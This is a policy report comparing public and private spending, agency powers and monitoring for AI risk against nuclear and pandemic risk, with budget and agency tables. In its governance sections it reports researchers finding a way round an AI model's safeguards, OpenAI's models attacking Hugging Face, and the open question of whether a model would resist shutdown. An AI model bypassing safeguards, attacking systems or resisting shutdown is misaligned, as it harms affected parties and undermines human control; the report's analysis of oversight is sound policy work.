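The main American body for testing frontier models is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Congress has given it $10 million a year since fiscal 2024. The administration requested more money for fiscal 2027, but the Senate's bill, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), was still a committee draft on 12 November.

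CAISSI also has a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal computer systems. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, adds half the loan to the appropriation and puts CAISSI's current funding at about $15 million. That figure is fair for one year but shouldn't be used for later years, because the loan is running out. The loan also has a narrower purpose than the appropriation, since it pays for testing models so that federal agencies can adopt AI safely.

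CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Congress's instructions for fiscal 2026, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill*, set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI work, of which "up to" $10 million was for CAISSI. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives slightly higher figures of $56 million and $11 million.

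Those are the amounts NIST is allowed to commit, and it doesn't always commit them in the same year. In fiscal 2025 it had $51 million for AI and committed $38.2 million of it. The remainder helped raise its planned commitments for fiscal 2026 to $70 million. Commitments would therefore rise by more than 80 percent between the two years, though the appropriation rose by only 10 percent.

Most of the NIST line would fail the test. It pays for measuring the performance, reliability and security of AI systems in general, and NIST justifies it as a way to "solidify American dominance in AI innovation". Even CAISI's share has mixed purposes, because NIST wants the centre both to test models for cyber, chemical and biological threats and to speed the adoption of American AI abroad. People who want more testing use similar language. In April, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy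 group, led 25 other organisations in asking Congress for more NIST money, in a letter that stressed America's competitive edge. One signatory was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction.

Britain spends much more. Its science department, DSIT (2025), planned £66 million for UK AISI in 2025/26, then £60 million a year until 2029/30. That £60 million is about $80 million at the October exchange rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (£120 million to $161 million). This is consistent with the Associated Press's count in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

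The gap between UK AISI's budget and CAISI's will probably widen. If the government spreads October's extra £120 million over the three financial years from April 2027 to March 2030, UK AISI will have £100 million a year, about 13 times CAISI's appropriation. The institute already has more than 100 technical staff, according to DSIT (2026). The same annual report, though, lists up to £500 million for a unit that backs British AI companies.

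IFP calculated that the United States would need to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the total government budget. That looks too high. UK AISI's £66 million is about 0.005 percent of Britain's roughly £1.35 trillion in public spending, and the same share of the roughly $7 trillion federal budget is about $350 million. Even this lower figure is 23 times what CAISI has.

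Other governments spend less than Britain, or spend it in ways that are harder to separate:

- **European Union.** The AI Office, part of the European Commission, started in 2024 with about €46.5 million. It enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, but it also promotes the use of AI in Europe, so the whole sum is mixed.
- **Canada.** The government launched its institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year.
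- **Singapore.** The institute grew out of a research centre that the government had set up in 2022 with S$50 million. Over five years that would be about US$8 million a year.
- **Japan and South Korea.** Both countries placed their institutes inside larger public technology bodies, which makes the cost of the safety work hard to isolate.

The American, British, Canadian and Singaporean institutes for testing and studying advanced AI together cost about $110 million a year. Adding the EU's entire starting budget brings the total to about $160 million. Even with a generous allowance for Japan and South Korea, national institutes of this kind probably cost less than $200 million a year. The nine nuclear-armed states spent about 600 times as much on their nuclear weapons in 2025.

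Public grants for safety research add much less to annual spending than the full value of the programmes. A British minister's answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, described the Alignment Project, a funding consortium led by UK AISI that is distributing up to £27 million for research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals. The UK government also opened a £5 million fund in March 2025 for research on AI misuse and on protecting critical systems. Both figures are programme totals, so only part of each belongs in an annual count. UK AISI runs both programmes, so adding them to its budget could count some of the money twice. Some of the Alignment Project's money also comes from other consortium members, including companies.

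### Philanthropy

Donors paid for nearly all AI safety work for most of the field's history. Toby Ord estimated that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites that figure and an estimate that donors in the effective altruism movement spent about $40 million in 2019. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, as national institutes opened.

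Philanthropy seems to have pulled ahead again in 2026. The *AI safety funder bulletin* gives figures, mostly estimates, for several large funders. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed more than $60 million in 2025. The running total on its website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June. Doubling that six-month rise gives about $354 million for 2026. Macroscopic Ventures mentioned in a job advertisement that it planned to give $100 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced $20 million to $40 million.

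Those three come to about $480 million, several times what the national institutes spend. The total could be too high, because one very large grant in the spring may have inflated Longview's figure, and donors who give through Longview might also be counted elsewhere under their own names. It could also be too low, because it leaves out some big funders. The bulletin's figure for one of them is a guess based on $130 million in grants made so far and a plan to give away $1 billion across all causes.

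Investors have also put about $268 million into start-ups that sell safety tools or research, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*. This money should be listed separately. Investors expect a return, so it goes where customers will pay, which may not be where the risk of catastrophe is greatest.

### What the companies spend

Nobody outside the AI companies knows what they spend on safety. The closest thing to a public number is a headcount. In March 2026, Olson roughly estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

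IFP estimates that a technical employee costs the American government about $350,000 a year, including overheads. If a company researcher costs three times that, 300 of them, about as many people as a large airliner carries, cost about $300 million a year. The threefold multiple is a guess, and the total leaves out the computing power used in safety experiments, which could easily double it.

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together put roughly $400 billion into capital projects in 2025, mostly data centres, though Amazon's share includes warehouses. The $300 million for safety would be less than a tenth of 1 percent of that. If the true figure were ten times higher, it would still be under 1 percent. The comparison is a little unfair, because safety staff are a running cost while a data centre lasts for years, and because OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power. No plausible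 correction for these differences would close the gap.

The companies' own figures would be hard to check because accounting rules don't require a company to report safety as a separate cost, and there is no agreed definition of safety spending. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both less likely to do harm and easier to sell, so a company could truthfully book that work as safety or as product development. Promises are hard to check too. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on controlling superintelligent systems, but it disbanded the team in May 2024.

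*How much of AI labs' research is safety*, from January 2026, counts publications instead of spending. It uses the titles and dates of research that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published. A language model judged how likely each title was to be about safety, capabilities or something else, and the paper estimates from this how each company's safety share changed over time.

The researchers acknowledge that the shares of safety research aren't comparable across companies, because DeepMind lists its papers in an index while OpenAI and Anthropic choose what to put on their websites. The method also doesn't measure spending. A paper that took one person a month counts the same as one that took millions of dollars of computing, and research that a company keeps secret doesn't count at all. Companies have a commercial reason to keep capabilities work secret, so safety's share of published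 research is probably higher than its share of all research.

The table lists the current figures. Most of the private ones are estimates, and several of the public ones cover more than one year.

| Item | Period | Amount | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public** | | | |
| CAISSI appropriation | Fiscal 2026 | $10m | Mostly risk reduction |
| Loan to CAISSI | Fiscal 2025–26 | $10m over two years | Testing for federal use of AI |
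| NIST AI line, including CAISSI | Fiscal 2026 | $56m | Mixed, mostly promotion |
| UK AISI | 2026/27 (plan) | £60m | Risk reduction |
| UK AISI, extra money | Announced October 2026 | £120m in all | Risk reduction |
| Alignment Project | 2026 | up to £27m in all | Risk reduction, partly private |
| EU AI Office | 2024 (start-up) | about €46.5m | Mixed |
| Canadian institute | From 2024 | C$50m over five years | Risk reduction |
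| Singaporean institute | From 2022 | S$50m in all | Risk reduction |
| **Private** | | | |
| Three philanthropic funders | 2026 (estimate) | about $480m | Risk reduction |
| Company safety staff | 2026 (rough guess) | about $300m | Mixed |
| Equity in safety start-ups | Running total | about $268m | Mixed |

### The three hazards compared

The ratios depend on which budget lines each total includes, so it helps to calculate them in several ways. The American figures are the easiest to compare because Congress funds work on all three hazards.

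The narrow count covers only prevention. For AI, that is CAISSI's $15 million. For nuclear war, it is about $1.84 billion, which is the nonproliferation account minus funding for its counterterrorism and emergency teams. Pandemic prevention has no total of its own, so the count uses the $308 million for pandemic influenza, although most of that is for response.

A broader civilian count adds response spending and budgets that serve several purposes. For AI, it includes the whole NIST line and the Commerce Department bureau that controls exports, including AI chips. Americans for Responsible Innovation puts that bureau's fiscal 2026 funding at $235 million. Counting all of it overstates AI spending, because the bureau also controls many other goods, some of them useful for making nuclear or biological weapons. The AI total is $296 million, compared with $2.65 billion for preventing and responding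 to nuclear attack and $4.4 billion for the federal preparedness office and grants to state health departments combined.

If the count includes both deterrence and military AI, the four Pentagon contracts at their full value bring the AI total to about $1.1 billion. This total understates military AI spending, which goes far beyond four contracts, but overstates what the contracts cost in any one year. The loosest count also includes the $5 billion science pledge, as if the government would spend it all in one year.

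| What the count includes | AI | Pandemics | Nuclear war | Pandemic dollars per AI dollar | Nuclear dollars per AI dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, prevention only | $15m | $308m (stand-in) | $1.84bn | 21 | 123 |
| US, all civilian spending on the risk | $296m | $4.4bn | $2.65bn | 15 | 9 |
| US, with military spending | $1.1bn | $4.4bn | $85bn | 4 | 78 |
| US, with the science pledge as well | $6.1bn | $4.4bn | $85bn | 0.7 | 14 |
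| UK, with nuclear weapons | $80m | $2.0bn | $12.6bn | 25 | 157 |

The loosest count of American AI spending is about 400 times the narrowest, because general spending on AI is so much larger than spending on its dangers. For nuclear spending the ratio is about 46, nearly all of it due to deterrence. Comparisons that use a narrow count for one hazard and a loose count for the other therefore give very different answers. Comparing CAISI's budget with the whole nuclear budget gives about $5,700 of nuclear spending for each AI dollar. Comparing everything labeled "AI" with nuclear prevention alone makes AI look better funded by more than three to one.

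Most of those mixtures are mistakes, and the rows aren't equally good. The two civilian rows come closest to counting the same kind of thing for each hazard, and in both, AI gets at most a ninth of what either older hazard gets. The only American row where AI gets more than pandemics includes $5 billion that has nothing to do with safety. So the United States doesn't have parity by amount on any reasonable count, though the size of the shortfall is much less certain than a single ratio would suggest.

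Britain is no closer than the United States to spending equal amounts on these risks, even when its nuclear weapons are excluded. It spends about 25 times UK AISI's budget on biological security, compared with 21 times in the narrow American count. The British ratio would fall to 15 if the institute gets £100 million a year. The biological figure also covers animal and plant diseases, so the gap for human pandemics is smaller.

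### Should private safety spending count?

All of these ratios count only public money, though a dollar spent on making a model safer does the same good whoever spends it. AI companies could fairly point out that firms in other industries pay for much of their safety work. Nuclear utilities pay for their own guards and safety systems, and their fees cover most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget. Drug makers pay for the trials that test whether a medicine is safe.

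The analogy is imperfect because utilities and drug makers don't get to decide how much safety is enough. A drug maker can't sell a drug without running trials, and regulators examine the results. In the United States, AI companies' safety work is largely voluntary. A company could halve its safety team, and the public might never find out. The case for counting company spending is much stronger when the law requires it and outsiders can inspect it. Some company testing in Europe may now meet that standard, because the EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks.

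Counting private money would also raise the total for AI far more than the totals for pandemics and nuclear war. Utilities' safety spending guards against reactor accidents, so it would add almost nothing to the nuclear war total. Drug companies' research would add something to the pandemic total, though little for the rare threats whose vaccines the government has to fund. Adding the philanthropic and company estimates to CAISSI's $15 million would raise the narrow AI total to about $800 million, more than twice the influenza line and over 40 percent of spending on nuclear prevention. Some of that money comes from outside the United States, and more than a third of it is based on the guess about company staff.

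Private spending should be excluded when judging whether a government has made AI a priority, since the government didn't spend the money and can't direct it. But it must be included when judging parity by return, because it changes what the next public dollar can achieve. If companies already pay for routine tests of their own models, a government gains little by repeating them and more by paying for work the companies have no incentive to do, such as checking their results.

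## Comparing the national agencies

To check parity by function, an official can look at who does six national jobs for each hazard. A named official has to answer for the problem. Someone also has to license dangerous activities, inspect the licence holders, fund countermeasures that companies wouldn't pay for themselves, run exercises and respond to emergencies. Licensing and inspection need legal power as well as staff, because companies can refuse requests that have no legal force.

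### Nuclear danger

In the United States, nobody below the president is responsible for the danger of nuclear war as a whole. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is responsible for part of it. Congress created the agency in 2000 as a partly independent body inside the Department of Energy, and its small federal staff supervises tens of thousands of contractors at weapons laboratories and factories. It rarely needs to compel anyone, because the government owns the sites and hires the firms that run them. The agency also does two more of the six jobs, funding countermeasures through its detection research and responding through its emergency teams.

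The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has strong legal powers over the plants it licenses. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes it illegal to run a reactor without a licence. The commission stations inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and it can fine an operator or order a plant to shut. Each plant must also rehearse an emergency at least every two years while federal officials watch and grade the response.

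The commission has no authority over the warhead factories. A small safety board oversees those sites. It can only recommend changes, but the law requires the energy secretary to accept or reject each recommendation in public. So even in the nuclear field, some oversight relies on expertise and publicity.

### Pandemics

Governments can't license a virus that jumps from an animal to a person, but they can regulate vaccines, drugs and laboratories. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which vaccines and drugs companies may sell. Under a 2002 law, the CDC and the Department of Agriculture register and inspect the laboratories that hold the most dangerous germs. ASPR, whose top post Congress created in 2006, funds countermeasures and helps run the response.

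The CDC has limited power over the public. A 1944 law lets it detain travellers who may carry certain diseases, but the states hold most other quarantine powers. In 2021 the Supreme Court ended the CDC's nationwide ban on evictions because the justices thought the 1944 law almost certainly didn't authorize it. Leadership of pandemic preparedness is also weak. Congress created a White House office to coordinate it in 2022, but the Trump administration left the office nearly unstaffed in 2025.

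Britain's equivalent of the CDC is the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which the government set up in 2021. It tracks outbreaks, runs laboratories and advises ministers, and it took part in a large national pandemic exercise in autumn 2025. It has little power to compel people. If a patient refuses to isolate, the local council has to ask a magistrate for an order, and only ministers can impose wider restrictions. The agency can work without strong powers because other officials have them and usually act on its advice.

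### A testing centre with no powers

CAISI's tests are the closest the United States comes to inspecting frontier models, but they depend on the companies' consent. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes earlier agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave the centre access to major new models before and after release. The agreements didn't cover some frontier companies and didn't require anyone to publish the results.

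No law establishes the US centre, so each administration can reshape it. In June 2025 the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the centre's Biden-era name and called it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It renamed the centre again in the autumn of 2026. The new name is consistent with an executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" across the executive branch, described in Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*.

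The centre's leadership has changed even faster. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. His successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, is now also its acting director. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

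Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre, so the arrangement is less certain than the rest of the story.

The halt to publication may matter most. American road-safety officials crash cars into walls, publish the results and can write binding standards. CAISI can't write such standards, so publishing was its main way to put pressure on a company. If only the White House and the company see a test result, nobody else can tell whether either acted on it.

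### Britain and the European Union

UK AISI resembles UKHSA, but without the backing of magistrates and ministers. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. It is part of the science department, has no statute of its own, and can't block a release. The government promised in July 2024 to put binding requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but the institute still depends on companies to grant access voluntarily.

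The EU, by contrast, has written the powers into law. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to document them, and has placed additional risk duties on makers of the most powerful ones. Since August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce those duties. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, and order companies to restrict or withdraw them. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

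This is still weaker than a reactor licence, because a company doesn't need the EU's approval before it releases a model. The AI Office also has to hire people who can find dangerous abilities in models that their developers understand far better. The EU created its powers before it had built this expertise, whereas Britain built the expertise first.

| Body | Legal basis | Staff | What it can compel |
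|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA | Act of Congress, in force 2000 | Fewer than 2,000 federal, tens of thousands of contractors | Its own contractors |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Laws of 1954 and 1974 | Fewer than 3,000 | Licences, inspections, fines, shutdowns |
| ASPR | Law of 2006 | About 1,000 in 2025 | Little itself; the health secretary declares emergencies |
| CDC | Law of 1944 and later acts | About 13,000 before the 2025 job cuts | Detention of some travellers, laboratory inspections |
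| UKHSA | Agency of the health department | About 5,000 | Little itself; councils, courts and ministers act |
| CAISSI | None of its own | Very few | Nothing |
| UK AISI | None of its own | Over 100 technical staff | Nothing |
| EU AI Office | AI Act of 2024 | More than 125 in 2025 | Documents, evaluations, fines, withdrawal of models |

### How the United States acted without an agency

The order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 is much milder than the "FDA for AI" that, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, some American officials had spoken of. The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and codes,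 uses them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a model with other trusted partners. Under one clause, nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing.

The order gave the work mainly to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Commerce Department, which houses CAISSI, got only a consulting role. The threshold depends on cyber skill alone, so a model that could help design a biological virus would fall below it unless it was also good at hacking. The order provided no new money. It told the Treasury to lead a clearinghouse for software flaws, but the Congressional Research Service found that the department hadn't specifically requested funds for one in 2027.

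Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a much stronger tool. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, from two models it had released on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was available for general use, while Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, was available to selected cyber defenders. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

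Officials acted because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but the two sides disagreed about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models found the same software flaws. It adds that Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw in one case, and that every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

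Anthropic stood to benefit from that finding. It also said that CAISI researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. That should have helped settle the argument, but outsiders had only Anthropic's account of what the testers concluded.

On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models and computing power for testing.

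The legal basis for the controls was shaky. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the department probably sent an "is informed" letter, which lets it require a company to get an export licence immediately, without issuing a public rule. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. The regulations treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Using software on a remote server hasn't traditionally counted as one, which is why the House passed a bill in January to cover it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog also raised doubts about whether the export rules fit. The controls lasted only 18 days, so no court tested the theory.

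### Is this licensing?

At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners instead of the public. Officials cleared a wider launch in July. In the left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that these steps together amount to licensing. He points out that OpenAI had just watched the government switch off a rival's models, so it hardly consented freely. Right-leaning analysts reached the same view, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already called the order an involuntary approval scheme.

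One can reasonably dispute the label, because both companies released their models within weeks, the order disclaims licensing, and no law punishes a developer who ignores the framework. An analysis on the legal site Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop a mandatory scheme with no law behind it. The CDC's court defeat over its eviction ban supports that prediction, but a company has to sue before a court can help, and one with government contracts and a planned share sale may prefer to comply.

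The government decided when two leading models reached the public, so "licensing" fairly describes the effect, but it lacked the rest of a licensing system. Reactor operators know the rules in advance, and a reactor's opponents can ask for a hearing or go to court. By contrast, the administration finished its framework for AI models in early August and kept it secret. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the result "almost vibes-based" and blamed a failure to hire experts beforehand.

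The secrecy also affects other countries. When Conner (2026) published *The Many Open Questions* on the legal site Lawfare in October, outsiders still couldn't tell which models the framework covered or whether it barred developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose early access to American models, and it has no legal power to regain it.

The table shows who does each of the six jobs in the United States.

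| Job | Nuclear | Pandemics | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own the problem | President; NNSA for warheads and material | Health secretary | Unclear; a White House task force since October 2026 |
| License | Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for civilian uses | FDA for medicines; CDC and Agriculture for laboratories | Nobody by law; the White House and Commerce in practice |
| Inspect | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | CDC and Agriculture | CAISSI and NSA, if companies agree |
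| Fund countermeasures | NNSA | ASPR | No dedicated body |
| Run exercises | Nuclear Regulatory Commission, NNSA, emergency managers | ASPR and CDC | CISA, a few cyber drills |
| Respond | NNSA and emergency managers | ASPR, CDC and states | CISA for cyberattacks; Commerce through export controls |

### The task force and the bills

Trump announced the White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its job is to coordinate federal policy and deal with industry and the public. This gives the United States something closer to a single body responsible for AI than it had before. But a president can abolish a task force as easily as he created it, and the White House describes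 its aim as keeping the United States ahead. In September, Trump had also asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, without explaining who would check it.

H.R. 9363, a bill by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would give CAISSI a firmer base by writing it into law, and would rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Members put off deciding how much money the centre should get and whether to lift the cap on how many technical experts it can hire.

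The law would make the centre harder to abolish but wouldn't necessarily give it any powers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), a separate bill that the California Democrat Ted Lieu introduced in April, would also establish the centre. It would bar any agency from regulating a company with information that the company gave the centre. It adds no duty to share data and would expire after six years. The ban on regulatory use might persuade companies to be frank with the centre's testers, but it would also stop regulators from acting on an alarming finding until someone discovered the problem independently.

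The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, comes much closer to regulation. It would require large developers to publish safety plans and report on new models, and licensed private auditors would check them. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a model, including one used only inside a company. That would fill a gap, since the June order covers only models on their way to release. In return, the bill would stop states from passing new laws on the same subjects.

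The FRONTIER Act's weak point is its plan for who would carry it out. Under a June draft, CAISI would have certified the auditors, according to Cybersecurity Dive. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a LessWrong essay, argues that the introduced version does little to set up the office that would enforce it. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, one co-sponsor wanted to add rules on containing models and hold a committee vote in September. Any of these bills not law by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, will lapse.

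### One agency or several

The main argument for a single AI agency is that skilled testers are scarce. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in July that they can easily earn more in the private sector and that the government should recruit them for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. If the NSA, the health department and the Commerce Department each build a team, they will compete for the same few hundred people. With a single agency, it would also be clear who was responsible for a failure, which it was not in the June episode.

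The main argument for spreading the work across agencies is that AI mostly makes existing dangers worse. Health and defence laboratories employ the people who know whether a model's advice on a virus would work, so a new agency would have to hire them away or consult them. The pandemic system is split among many bodies and still has vaccines, laboratory inspections and a stockpile.

The Atomic Energy Commission shows the risk of giving one agency every job. Until 1975 it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress abolished it partly because critics thought it favoured promotion over regulation. CAISI already has a version of this problem because it both tests American AI and promotes it abroad. In a June blueprint, annotated in the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI proposed making CAISI the leading federal body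 while blocking state laws. A strong central agency could be a good idea even if OpenAI wants one, but an agency that replaced state rules without gaining powers of its own would leave companies with less oversight than they have now.

It is sensible to have one technical body and leave enforcement to others. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends this split, with CAISI supplying test methods while other officials license and enforce, which would be close to the British public health model. The split would leave a gap on loss of control, because nobody in government outside CAISI has a reason to study whether a model would resist being switched off. The law should assign at least that job to a specific body, and CAISI is the obvious candidate.

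### Independence and closeness to the White House

People who welcome CAISSI's closer ties to the White House argue that these ties could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They also have a point about speed, because the White House and the commerce secretary made the decisions in June, and testers far from both may find that nobody reads their work. Critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry.

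The June episode suggests another danger, which is that officials could treat a company harshly for reasons unrelated to safety. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. When the export controls came, the defence secretary celebrated them as proof that he had been right to drop the company. The controls may still have been justified, but a public finding from testers independent of both sides would have made that easier to believe.

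Establishing an agency by law doesn't guarantee its independence. Nuclear regulatory commissioners serve fixed terms, yet Trump removed one in June 2025. The White House fired the CDC director that August, less than a month after the Senate confirmed her. In 2020, political appointees tried to change the CDC's weekly scientific reports on Covid-19. AI testers would probably face similar pressure under any structure, and CAISI has the least protection because no law establishes it.

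Protecting the centre's findings may be more practical than protecting its director. Lieu's bill would give the centre's staff confidential ways to report interference with their science. Congress could also follow the nuclear safety board's model and require the commerce secretary to respond publicly to the centre's recommendations by a deadline. Neither step would need a large new agency, and officials could still keep dangerous technical details classified.

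## Comparing the monitoring

An agency can act only on dangers it knows about, so parity by function depends on monitoring as well as legal powers. An official comparing monitoring systems needs to know what each one counts, who must report, who may inspect and what happens after a breach.

### Nuclear material

Nuclear safeguards work much like a bank audit. A state with a full safeguards agreement gives the IAEA a list of all its nuclear material and the design of every facility that holds any. Operators divide each facility into zones, record what enters and leaves, and measure what each zone holds, usually once a year. They then work out how much is missing:

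material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Inspectors check the books, weigh and sample the material, and rely on cameras and seals between visits.

The IAEA bases its monitoring on the *significant quantity*, roughly the amount from which someone could make one bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within one month if the material could go almost straight into a bomb, three months if it is still inside spent fuel, and a year if it is low-enriched or natural uranium, which needs much more processing.

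These numbers are conventions, and critics think the plutonium figure is too high. The US Department of Energy disclosed in the 1990s that 4 kilograms of plutonium can be enough for a weapon.

Accounting works well for things that inspectors can count, such as fuel rods, but less well for liquids and powders. A large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel, might handle 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. A measurement error of 1 percent would make its accounts uncertain by about 80 kilograms. For inspectors to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a theft, with a 5 percent false alarm rate, the missing amount would have to be about 3.3 times that uncertainty, or 264 kilograms (33 significant quantities). The IAEA therefore takes stock more often at such plants and adds cameras and resident inspectors.

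If the figures don't match, the agency asks for an explanation and can request a special inspection. Its 35-member board can find the state in breach and report it to the UN Security Council. In 1992 North Korea declared about 90 grams of separated plutonium, but the chemistry of the inspectors' samples suggested that it had made more. North Korea refused a special inspection the next year and the board reported it, but the inspectors couldn't stop the weapons programme.

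Safeguards can also lose track of material. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, IAEA inspectors could no longer verify about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, or about ten significant quantities. But the agency could at least estimate how much material it could no longer verify.

### Nuclear explosions

The test-ban network monitors for the explosion itself, so it doesn't need the tester's cooperation. The treaty provides for 337 facilities, and more than 300 are in place. The 337 consist of 170 seismic stations for vibrations in the ground, 11 stations for sound in the oceans, 60 for very low-pitched sound in the air, 80 for radioactive particles, and 16 laboratories. Half of the particle stations also monitor for radioactive xenon gas.

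When a bomb goes off underground, the vibrations reach the nearest seismic stations within minutes, and the stations send their data to Vienna. Software there groups signals that could have come from the same place at the same time and produces a first list of events within about two hours. Over the following days, analysts correct the list and screen out natural events. Some earthquakes are deeper than anyone could have drilled. Earthquakes also make stronger surface waves than explosions of the same size, because a fault slips sideways while an explosion pushes outwards in every direction.

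Vibrations alone can't prove that an explosion was nuclear, because conventional explosives shake the ground too. The proof usually comes from xenon leaking out of the test site, which can take weeks. A station in Japan picked up the gas 55 days after North Korea's test of February 2013. The network can also detect small tests. More than 20 seismic stations recorded North Korea's first test, in 2006, even though its yield was below one kiloton and the network was little more than half built.

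The test-ban organisation gives its data and analysis to member states, and governments judge whether a test took place. If the treaty were in force, 30 of the 51 members of its executive council could order an on-site inspection.

### Outbreaks

Disease monitoring relies on governments to report their own outbreaks. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, health officials must assess whether an unusual outbreak has a serious impact on public health, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could well spread across borders, and whether it could well lead to restrictions on travel or trade. Governments must report any event that meets at least two of these criteria. They must always report four diseases, including smallpox and any new type of human influenza.

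National officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent report and then 24 hours to notify the WHO. The WHO can also follow up press reports and rumours, and the country must give an initial reply within 24 hours. But the WHO can't send in inspectors uninvited or fine anyone. Governments also have a reason to delay, because honest reporting can lead to trade and travel bans.

China's delay in reporting SARS led to the present rules. The disease appeared in southern China in November 2002, but China didn't tell the WHO until February 2003. The regulations then in force covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no duty to report a new disease. In 2005 member states replaced that list with the four questions, which officials can answer before they have identified the cause.

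Delays have continued under the new rules. Ebola spread in Guinea from December 2013, but health workers mistook it for other diseases and nobody identified it until March 2014. A reporting deadline could not have helped, because officials had nothing to report. With Covid-19, officials knew of the outbreak but were slow to share details. The WHO's China office learned of it on 31 December 2019 from a statement on the Wuhan health commission's website. The WHO asked for details the next day, and Chinese officials replied on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline.

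### Reporting laws for AI

AI law's closest equivalent to a significant quantity is the amount of computing used to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the model's maker must notify the European Commission within two weeks. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶. A company with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and in use 40 percent of the time, would pass the EU's threshold in about three days and California's in 29.

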